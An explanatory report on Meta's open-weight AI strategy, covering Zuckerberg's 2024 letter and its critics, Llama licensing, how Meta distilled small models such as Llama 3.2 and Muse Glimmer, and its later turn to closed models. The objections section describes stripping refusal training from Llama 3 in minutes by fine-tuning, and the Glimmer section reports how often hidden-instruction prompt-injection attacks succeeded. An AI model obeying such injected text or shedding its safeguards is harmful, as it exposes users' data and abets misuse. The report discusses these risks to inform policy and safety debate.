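# Meta and Mark Zuckerberg on open-weight AI and small distilled models

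## What did Zuckerberg argue in 2024, and what are the objections?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released a family of AI language models called Llama between 2023 and 2025. Anyone could download them, while OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models on their own servers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended that choice in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and predicted that downloadable models would become the industry standard. By July 2025 Meta's position had shifted, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). Another essay in favour of openness followed in August 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

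### Open weights and the Llama family

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer combines them with the text a user has typed to work out what text should come next. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until it predicts that text well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

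An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's products or a paid interface. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal drafts or texts in a minority language, so that it does one job better. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

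Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 and let most businesses use it. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. On 23 July 2024, the day of Zuckerberg's letter, Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Meta trained the largest on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to its *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). Meta presented it as the first downloadable model to be among the most capable in existence at the time.

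### The case in the letter

Zuckerberg began by saying he expected AI to develop much as operating systems had. In the early days of high-performance computing, large technology companies each built their own closed version of the Unix operating system, and few people imagined that such advanced software could be developed any other way. Linux then offered source code that anyone could read and change. Developers first adopted it because it was cheap and they could modify it. Zuckerberg said it eventually also became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, and it now underlies cloud computing and most phones.

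Two of the letter's forecasts are definite enough to check. Zuckerberg wrote that Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models, but that Llama 3 was already competitive with the best. Meta expected future Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" "starting next year", meaning 2025. He also predicted that the Llama 3.1 release would be an inflection point at which "most developers begin to primarily use open source", and that the practice would grow from there. He named no benchmark for "most advanced" and no date by which most developers would have switched.

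Developers were attracted mainly by control. They could fine-tune or distil a model of whatever size they needed on their own data, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. No supplier could alter the model they relied on, change the terms or stop serving it. Zuckerberg also said that running the 405-billion-parameter model on one's own hardware would cost roughly half as much as using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship. This is the weakest of these arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a commentary from the week of the release, quotes Alyssa Vance's list of what a company would need to get that price, including millions of dollars' worth of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock. A company with less traffic would be paying for hardware it wasn't fully using.

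Zuckerberg was open about what Meta stood to gain. Apple's fees and rules had for years limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want a competitor's closed AI model to limit the company in the same way. He argued that Llama needed an ecosystem of tools and services to be a safe foundation, and that outsiders would build one only if they could have the model itself. He also argued that Meta would lose little by giving Llama away, because competition was too close for any single model to provide a lasting lead and because selling access to models "isn't our business model", in a passage reproduced by the technology writer John Gruber (2024).

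Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg's argument was contradictory. He asked why Meta would spend so much on Llama if others would have equally strong models, and why it would give Llama away if they wouldn't. But the argument is consistent if all the rival models are closed, because without Llama, Meta would have to build on a competitor's product even if many companies had equally strong models.

The third part of the letter covered how open release would affect everyone else. Zuckerberg argued that it would give more people access to AI's benefits, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and make AI safer. Most of the criticism has focused on the safety claim.

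### The safety argument

Zuckerberg divided harms into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional harms are those that nobody running the system wanted, such as bad health advice or catastrophic scenarios in which an AI system pursues some goal to humanity's detriment. He put most public worries about AI in this category. He argued that many more people can examine an open system, so they will find more of its flaws, as they have with open source software.

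On intentional harm, Zuckerberg argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, the first question is whether a model helps a wrongdoer more than a quick Google search would. He allowed that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms. In that case, he thought safety would depend on the balance of power, and he wanted AI spread widely enough for large actors to check small ones. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and big institutions will have the advantage because they have far more computing power. His example was Meta's own social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch attackers who use smaller ones.

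That leaves hostile states, which have their own computing power. Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed would not stop a state such as China from getting them, because its spies are good, the weights would fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from able to prevent the theft. If models were closed, he argued, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without it.

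Zuckerberg's answer on unintentional harm relies heavily on comparing AI with other software. Mowshowitz pointed out that people who run Linux want it to be secure for themselves, and that what is safe for them is generally safe for others. Someone running a capable AI model may prefer to take risks that fall on other people. Some harms also arise because everyone follows their own incentives, without malice or error, and these don't fit easily into either of Zuckerberg's categories. Mowshowitz went too far in complaining that Zuckerberg never mentioned catastrophic risk, since the letter does so in passing. But Zuckerberg's appeal to greater scrutiny is a weak answer to a failure that gives no second chance. In Meta's favor, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they found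 no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

### Four objections

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once it is released. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using and sharing it. Nor can the developer force users to install a fix, as the owner of a closed model can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, makes both points. Tse and colleagues call this an asymmetry, because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Their framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so the objection does not come only from developers of closed models.

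Meta replies that it tests its models before release, with people inside and outside the company trying to make them misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks such tests have little value unless the testers get a version without the safeguards, since determined users will have one. He nevertheless judged Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, safe enough and its release good on balance. But he was alarmed that Zuckerberg seemed committed to releasing every later model too, whatever it could do. The disagreement was therefore more about whether Meta would ever withhold a model than about Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg conceded that it might a year later, when he spoke of being "careful".

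Developers train both open and closed models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who has the weights can undo that training far more easily. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the group's work showed that removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took minutes, at trivial cost. To Ladish, the biggest difference was that OpenAI can shut down a customer's obviously malicious version of its model, while Meta cannot. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

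Joshua Saxe of Meta answered Ladish by pointing to the security tests that the company had published with the model and to its optional filters for dangerous inputs and outputs. The filters help businesses that want a safe product, but any user can leave them out. Meta's comparison with a search engine is a better reply, because if the model adds little to what anyone can look up, removing its safeguards adds little too. Ladish also acknowledged that most real attacks involving a language model had used GPT-4, because attackers want the best model available. That was a fair point in Meta's favour in 2024, but it holds only while open models are worse than closed ones, and Zuckerberg was promising that open models would catch up.

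The search-engine test resembles what specialists now call marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can amount to a large one. Every release may pass if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Zuckerberg's test compares models with ordinary search results, which change less, so it is stricter in that respect.

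A third objection is that attack may outpace defence. Zuckerberg's argument assumes that whenever both sides have similar models, the side with more computing power will win, but he did not show this. His example of Meta's social networks may even count against him. Mowshowitz noted that Meta wins there because its tools are better than the attackers', an advantage it would lose if both sides had the same tools. Some dangers also have no obvious defender with a large data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

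In computer security, the risk from open models depends partly on how far they lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before an equally capable model is available without access controls. The institute warned that they now have less time to prepare, The Decoder reported. Meta would probably reply that defenders need good models too, and Tse and colleagues agree that security teams benefit from being able to adapt a model and run it on their own systems. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer probably differs between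 computer security and biology.

The last main objection is that open release helps a country's rivals, and a test case arrived within months. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool, on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (published in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). Two of their three institutions belonged to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. A separate paper, by researchers at a state aviation company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company had few ways to enforce the ban. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised.

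China probably did not gain much from ChatBIT. The researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". They did not explain how they had measured performance or whether anyone was using the tool. Meta called the role of one outdated model irrelevant and, according to Fortune (2024), added that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, took the story as proof that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting American AI. The episode is good evidence that a licence does not stop a foreign army from using a model, though it does little to show that Llama made that army stronger.

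Zuckerberg's more general answer was that China would steal closed weights anyway. The researcher Lennart Heim, also quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that a thief would keep the model secret, whereas a release also gives it to every criminal group. Heim also thought weights were easier to protect than ideas because the files are so large. At two bytes per weight, the biggest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a drive but is harder to move out of a data centre unnoticed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. Successful thefts may stay hidden, however, and according to the report, AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Mowshowitz added that if Zuckerberg was right that nobody can keep a model secret, the sensible conclusion would be to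 stop dangerous models before anyone builds them.

### Is Linux a fair comparison?

Gruber doubted it, and the cost of training is a good reason for doubt. A programmer who dislikes something in Linux can change the source code and build a new version on an ordinary computer. Fine-tuning can change how Llama behaves, but it cannot turn Llama 3 into Llama 4. A new generation requires another training run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies pay for much of the work on Linux too, but the project would survive if any one of them left, whereas Meta pays for each Llama training run and decides whether there will be another.

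Open weights give developers only partial independence from Meta. A developer who moves from a closed model to Llama is safe from sudden changes to the version already downloaded, because Meta cannot recall a release, but depends on Meta for the next version. Zuckerberg acknowledged as much when he wrote that Llama could become the standard only by being competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation". The comparison with Linux holds better for the software that runs Llama, since outsiders can improve it and Meta can adopt their work.

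### The licence and the words "open source"

Linux users also have a freedom that Llama's licence withholds, though the Llama 3.1 licence removed one important restriction. The Llama 2 terms had barred people from using the model to improve other language models (Fortune, 2023). The ban also covered the model's outputs, and the Llama 3 terms kept it. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that Meta deleted this clause in July 2024. Outsiders could then lawfully distil the 405-billion-parameter model into smaller models of their own, which Zuckerberg's case for developers required.

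Several conditions remained in Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024):

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. A smaller firm that later grows past that number keeps its rights.
- Anyone who distributes a model or product containing Llama must display "Built with Llama". A distributed model that someone has trained on Llama's outputs must have a name beginning with "Llama".
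- Users must follow a list of prohibited uses, which covers military work and weapons but also the operation of critical infrastructure and transport technologies.
- A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property loses the licence. Meta can also end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software, says such terms disqualify Llama. Its definition forbids licences from discriminating against people, groups or fields of endeavour. The initiative objected on these grounds to Llama 2 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* and to the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The later statement also criticises the exclusion of people in the European Union, but that exclusion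 appears in other Llama licences, not the one for Llama 3.1.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source for AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and that its makers give details of the training data. Meta disagreed, and its spokesperson said that there was "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). This argument has some merit for data, since ordinary software has no real equivalent of a training set. But it does not answer the older complaint about who may use Llama and for what, which does not depend on a new definition.

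The missing data also limits the thorough scrutiny on which Zuckerberg based his claim that open models are safer. Outsiders can test how Llama behaves, but without the training data and code they cannot fully trace why it behaves that way, or repeat the training to check Meta's account of it. The other benefits in his argument, which are fine-tuning, privacy and independence from a supplier, require only the weights. When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Meta described it as "open weight" rather than open source, according to a Euronews article excerpted on the Open Source Initiative's press page.

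## How did Meta make its small models from larger ones, and how much was lost?

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg encouraged developers to use the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to train smaller models of their own. On 25 September, Meta released Llama 3.2, which included two small text-only models meant for phones. They have 1.23 billion and 3.21 billion parameters, and Meta calls them the 1B and the 3B. Meta made both by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and then training the result partly on larger models' predictions. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) and a model card describe the main steps but omit several details needed to repeat the work.

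### The Llama 3.2 recipe

Meta began with structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a trained network, such as layers or neurons, and leaves a smaller network of the normal kind. Removing only the individual weights that seem least useful keeps the network the same shape, so ordinary chips run it no faster. The released files show that the 1B has 16 layers and the 3B has 28, compared with 32 in the 8B, and that their layers are also narrower. Meta made all its cuts at once instead of alternating small cuts with retraining. It did not explain how it chose what to remove.

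A network that has lost most of its weights predicts text badly until it is trained further. Meta cut its small models from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens of publicly available text, according to its model card. At this stage, it also used the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every possible next token, before they are converted into probabilities.

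Meta did not include the 405B model among the teachers. It gave no reason, but a likely one is the computing power needed to run a model, which grows roughly in proportion to its size. The 405B is almost six times as large as the 70B.

Training took 370,000 GPU hours for the 1B and 460,000 for the 3B, on Nvidia's H100 chips. Generating the teachers' logits took another 86,000, for a total of 916,000. The 86,000 hours suggest that the larger teacher covered only part of the text. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes. Even at an H100's top speed of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the 70B could process only about 2.2 trillion tokens in that time. With faster 8-bit arithmetic it might process 4.4 trillion, less than half of the 9 trillion tokens.

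Meta then turned these text predictors into assistants through several rounds of further training. Each round had three parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers.
- In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a request, and Meta keeps the best for more training.
- Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.

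### What a student learns from logits

The usual loss function in distillation, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two terms:

Loss = (1 − λ) × (−ln q(true token)) + λ × Σ p ln(p / q)

Here q is the student's probability for a token, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The first term, cross-entropy, is the ordinary penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The developer picks λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much influence the teacher has.

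Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into her", and only three words can come next. The teacher assigns "cup" a probability of 0.7, "mug" 0.2 and "saucer" 0.1. The student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 = 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Training raises or lowers the student's score for each word by the difference between the target probability and the student's own. If the student gives "cup" a probability of 0.5, "mug" 0.3 and "saucer" 0.2, and the next word in the text is "cup", ordinary training sets the target to 1 for "cup" and 0 for the others. The changes are then +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. If the targets are instead the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the changes are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The student learns that "mug" is a reasonable choice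 and about twice as likely as "saucer", which it could not learn from the word "cup" alone.

The difference is larger when the next word is an unlikely one. If it is "saucer", ordinary training pushes "cup" down by 0.5, even though "cup" was the best guess. Over many copies of the same sentence these pushes would average out to the right proportions, but most passages appear only once. A good teacher therefore gives the student in one reading roughly what it would otherwise need many examples to learn, though the student also picks up any errors the teacher makes.

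Neither Meta's announcement nor its model card gives the loss function for Llama 3.2. Outsiders don't know how much weight Meta gave the teachers' probabilities, or how it divided the work between the 8B and 70B models.

### Which abilities survived?

The model card compares the finished assistants with the 8B. Raw percentages can mislead on multiple-choice tests because a model that guesses among four options will get about 25%, so the last two columns below show what share of the 8B's margin over guessing each small model kept. The last three tests have no fixed guessing score, so the calculation uses zero.

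| Test | 1B | 3B | 8B | Kept by 1B | Kept by 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 49.3 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 55% | 86% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 59.4 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 59% | 92% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 44.4 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 53% | 92% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 74% | 96% |
| BFCL V2 (calling software tools) | 25.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 38% | 100% |

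The 3B lost surprisingly little for a model 40% of the 8B's size. The 1B lost about half of the 8B's advantage in knowledge and maths and most of its ability to use tools, a serious weakness in a model that Meta promoted for phone assistants. It also scored only 24.5 on maths in languages other than English, against the 8B's 68.9.

The small models lost least at rewriting and summarising. The 1B model scored 41.6 on a rewriting test and 16.8 on a summarisation test, while the 8B scored 40.9 and 17.2. But these tests mostly measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they could miss factual mistakes that a reader would notice. The 3B tied with the 8B at 32.8 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but the tie means little because guessing would score 25.

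Some of what looks like lost knowledge may be difficulty with the test's format. The 1B model scored 32.2 on MMLU before its assistant training, not far above chance, and 49.3 afterwards. It is unlikely to have learnt that many new facts from practice at answering requests.

In return, the models run on a phone. On a OnePlus 12, the 1B produced 19 tokens a second and used 3.2 gigabytes of memory, while the 3B produced about 8 tokens a second and used 7.4 gigabytes. Meta later released quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely, mostly in 4 bits instead of 16. One quantised 1B produced 50 tokens a second and used 1.9 gigabytes. It lost only two points on MMLU, but its tool-use score fell from 25.7 to 15.9. A second quantised 1B, which Meta trained further at the lower precision, was slightly slower but scored 23.7 on tool use.

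### How much did the teachers help?

Meta justified distillation by saying that a small model can do better with a teacher than when trained from scratch. It did not publish a 1B or 3B model pruned the same way and trained on the same text without a teacher, so nobody outside the company can say how much the teacher's logits improved Llama 3.2.

The nearest controlled evidence comes from NVIDIA's Minitron project. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) compares several ways of training a model of about 4 billion parameters with equal computing power, including pruning it from a 15-billion-parameter model. A model that started from random weights scored about 24% on MMLU after 150 billion tokens, which is no better than guessing. A pruned model with ordinary training scored about 25%. Adding a teacher raised the pruned model's score to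 about 38%, although it saw only 100 billion tokens because running the teacher used part of the computing budget. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, the three scored about 46%, 51% and 51%, so the gain there came from pruning.

Llama 3.2 may not have gained as much from distillation, because Meta trained it on up to 90 times as many tokens. A model trained on that much text has more chance to learn without a teacher what it would have learnt quickly with one.

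NVIDIA also tried its method on Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta also started from. Sreenivas and colleagues cut it to about 4.5 billion weights and retrained it on 94 billion tokens (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). Their best version scored 60.5 on MMLU before any assistant training, compared with 58 for Meta's smaller 3B. The comparison is rough because the sizes and test set-ups differ, but a pruned model can evidently recover much of its parent's knowledge with about 1% of the tokens Meta used.

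Meta's MobileLLM-Pro, released in late 2025, has about a billion weights and was distilled from a newer teacher, Llama 4 Scout. Meta reported that it beat Llama 3.2 1B by 7.9% on average after training on fewer than 2 trillion tokens. That suggests Meta's methods had improved, but the two models also differ in design and training text, so the result doesn't show how much the newer teacher helped.

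### From codistillation to Muse Glimmer

Running a very large teacher over trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation. Meta reduced this computation for Llama 4 Maverick, which it released in April 2025. The teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training and was already producing predictions for much of the text that Maverick would read. Meta saved those predictions and used them as targets, a method it calls codistillation. It ran Behemoth separately only on text that Maverick alone would see. The loss function changed the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the true tokens during training. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta reported substantial improvements but gave no figures. One drawback is that an unfinished teacher makes worse predictions than a finished one.

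Meta used codistillation again for Muse Glimmer, a model with about 29.6 billion weights that it released openly on 10 August 2026. The teacher was Muse Spark, Meta's much stronger closed model. Glimmer is an agentic model, meant to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the Muse Glimmer team's technical report dated 26 October 2026, describes the training in far more detail than Meta had given for Llama 3.2.

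The team trained Glimmer as a new network instead of pruning a larger one. During Spark's pre-training, Meta saved Spark's 256 highest logits for each token, out of 202,048. Saving all of them would have taken almost 800 times as much storage. For the first 95% of Glimmer's pre-training, the team trained it only to match Spark's probabilities, with no separate penalty for missing the true token. But training on only the top 256 logits distorts the student's estimates of the rest, so the team used only the true tokens for the final 5%. The team also didn't use Spark's logits when it later trained Glimmer on long documents and agentic tasks, because it considered them less reliable there.

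The team used Spark as a teacher again after pre-training. Glimmer first learnt from examples that included Spark's successful attempts at tasks. The team then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities at every step of that answer. This matters because a model that has only copied good answers has had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and one early mistake in a long task can put it in a situation that none of its examples covered.

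The team found that on-policy distillation consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It also worked better than reinforcement learning alone. These comparisons are more direct than those Meta offered for Llama 3.2, but the report gives no numbers for them. There is also still no version of Glimmer pre-trained without a teacher.

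Quantisation did much less damage to Glimmer than to the 1B. At 16-bit precision, Glimmer's weights take up 55.7 gigabytes, too much for almost any home computer. The team compressed the language model to under 20 gigabytes for machines with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, and average accuracy on 15 tests fell only from 75.7% to 75.6%. A smaller version for 24-gigabyte machines scored 74.8%.

### How good is Glimmer?

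Meta compared Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows some of its results. The Spark column lists scores for Muse Spark 1.0 from *Muse Spark* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and from Design for Online's *Muse Spark* (2026), which repeats figures from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Spark 1.0 |
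|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas (using tools) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop) | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 | – |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 80.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 69.7 |
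| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.6 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 51.5 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 74 | 73 | 75 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 39.9 |

Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists 22 capability tests. Glimmer came first on 12 and lost 10, nearly all to Qwen. It won three of the eight tests scored by Artificial Analysis and nine of the other 14, most of which Meta ran itself. This doesn't necessarily mean Meta's testing was unfair, since several of its own tests measure the agentic work it built Glimmer for. But Raschka saw the same pattern in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, with Glimmer mostly ahead of Qwen3.6 on Meta's benchmarks and slightly behind it on Artificial Analysis' combined index.

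Glimmer did particularly well at agentic tasks in ten languages other than English, averaging 60.4, compared with 45.0 for Qwen and 37.5 for Gemma. Its safety results were mixed. In a test where attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads while working, the attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 40.3% for Qwen and 25.6% for Gemma. That rate is high for a model that may have access to someone's email.

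Glimmer's standing among small models soon slipped. Qubrid, a company that sells access to AI models, reported that Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' index, fifth of 140 open-weight models in its size class. A week after Glimmer's release, Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, as Willison (2026) noted. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* page later listed Glimmer at 6, against a median of 12 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, so the scores of 35 and 6 are not directly comparable. Glimmer's fall from near the top of its class to below the median is more informative, though harder tests may explain some of that too.

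The gap between Glimmer and its teacher, Spark, depends heavily on the task. Glimmer kept about 92% of Spark's margin over random guessing on GPQA Diamond, but only 55% of Spark's score on Humanity's Last Exam. It beat Spark at reasoning over long documents, which is possible because Glimmer had its own reinforcement learning after distillation, although the two models may have been tested on different versions of the benchmark. Meta does not say which version of Spark it used to train Glimmer. The gap to the newest version is much wider, at least in agentic work. Meta's *Muse Spark* page lists a score of 88.8 for Spark 1.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with Glimmer's 51.7.

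Factual knowledge seems to be the hardest thing to fit into a small model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that models with fewer than 32 billion weights were far worse than larger ones at recalling facts, even when the two scored the same on its overall index, and that longer reasoning could not make up the difference. Glimmer's results fit this. Raising its reasoning setting from low to high increased its score on competition maths from 69.7 to 94.7, but its score on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test that relies more on knowledge, rose only from 76.9 to 80.1. Longer reasoning helps a model work through a maths problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. This matters less for an agent with a web browser, which can look facts up.

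## How has Meta's position changed since Llama 4?

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said he expected each new Llama to be downloadable and, from 2025, to be the most advanced model in the industry. By August 2026, Meta was distilling Glimmer, a small open model, from a much stronger model that it kept closed. The change began with Llama 4, the first release that could have fulfilled his forecast.

### Llama 4 and the new lab

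Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for download on 5 April 2025. It advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it came from what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which nobody could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

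Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. He attributed uneven early results to hosting companies still setting up the models. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception as "middling", both among users and in independent rankings.

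Meta had also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with almost 2 trillion parameters, while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta never released it, so it has reached the public mainly through Maverick, which learnt from its predictions.

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg combined Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had founded Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake for about $14.3 billion. Two weeks later The New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the lab had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta replied that it would keep releasing leading open models but expected to train a mix of open and closed ones.

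Zuckerberg's next letter, published on 30 July, was about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across all domains. He wrote that this would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The letter was less of a reversal than it looked because, as Nolan points out, he had said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe. On the day of the letter, he also told investors that some new models were too large for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

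In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model code-named Avocado, which it might keep closed and sell access to. The team was using rivals' open models to train it, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

### Muse Spark and the paid interface

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its own app and on its website. Outside developers could build on it only if Meta chose them for a private preview, which made it even more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold, as Fortune (2026) noted. Meta's technical announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), does not mention open weights. Elsewhere, Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica. Neither statement gave a date or promised that the open models would be Meta's best.

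On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened the Meta Model API, which lets developers use the model in their own software for a fee. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* promotes the model for agentic tasks, the work businesses pay for most readily. According to Quartz (2026), Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its models. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta's shift from being the open alternative to OpenAI with Llama to being the low-cost competitor with Muse.

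In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that Meta, unlike closed developers, lost no revenue by giving its models away. Selling access to Muse weakens that argument, because Meta may lose customers who can download an equally good Muse model or rent it from a cheaper host. The loss would be small for now, since Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising, but selling access gives Meta a new reason to hold back its best model.

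### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that the new lab was "up and running". Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that the weights came under the standard Apache 2.0 software licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material. This licence has none of the special conditions in Llama's licences, and in that respect Glimmer is more open than any Llama model.

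Glimmer is also small. Meta had promised an open version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 too, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. On 15 October, Meta followed with a large open model, Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion "active" ones for any given token. This keeps the computation manageable, though the whole model must still fit in memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

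The licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Meta says its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others must pay or cannot use it. Meta also gave the model additional safety training because it was releasing the weights.

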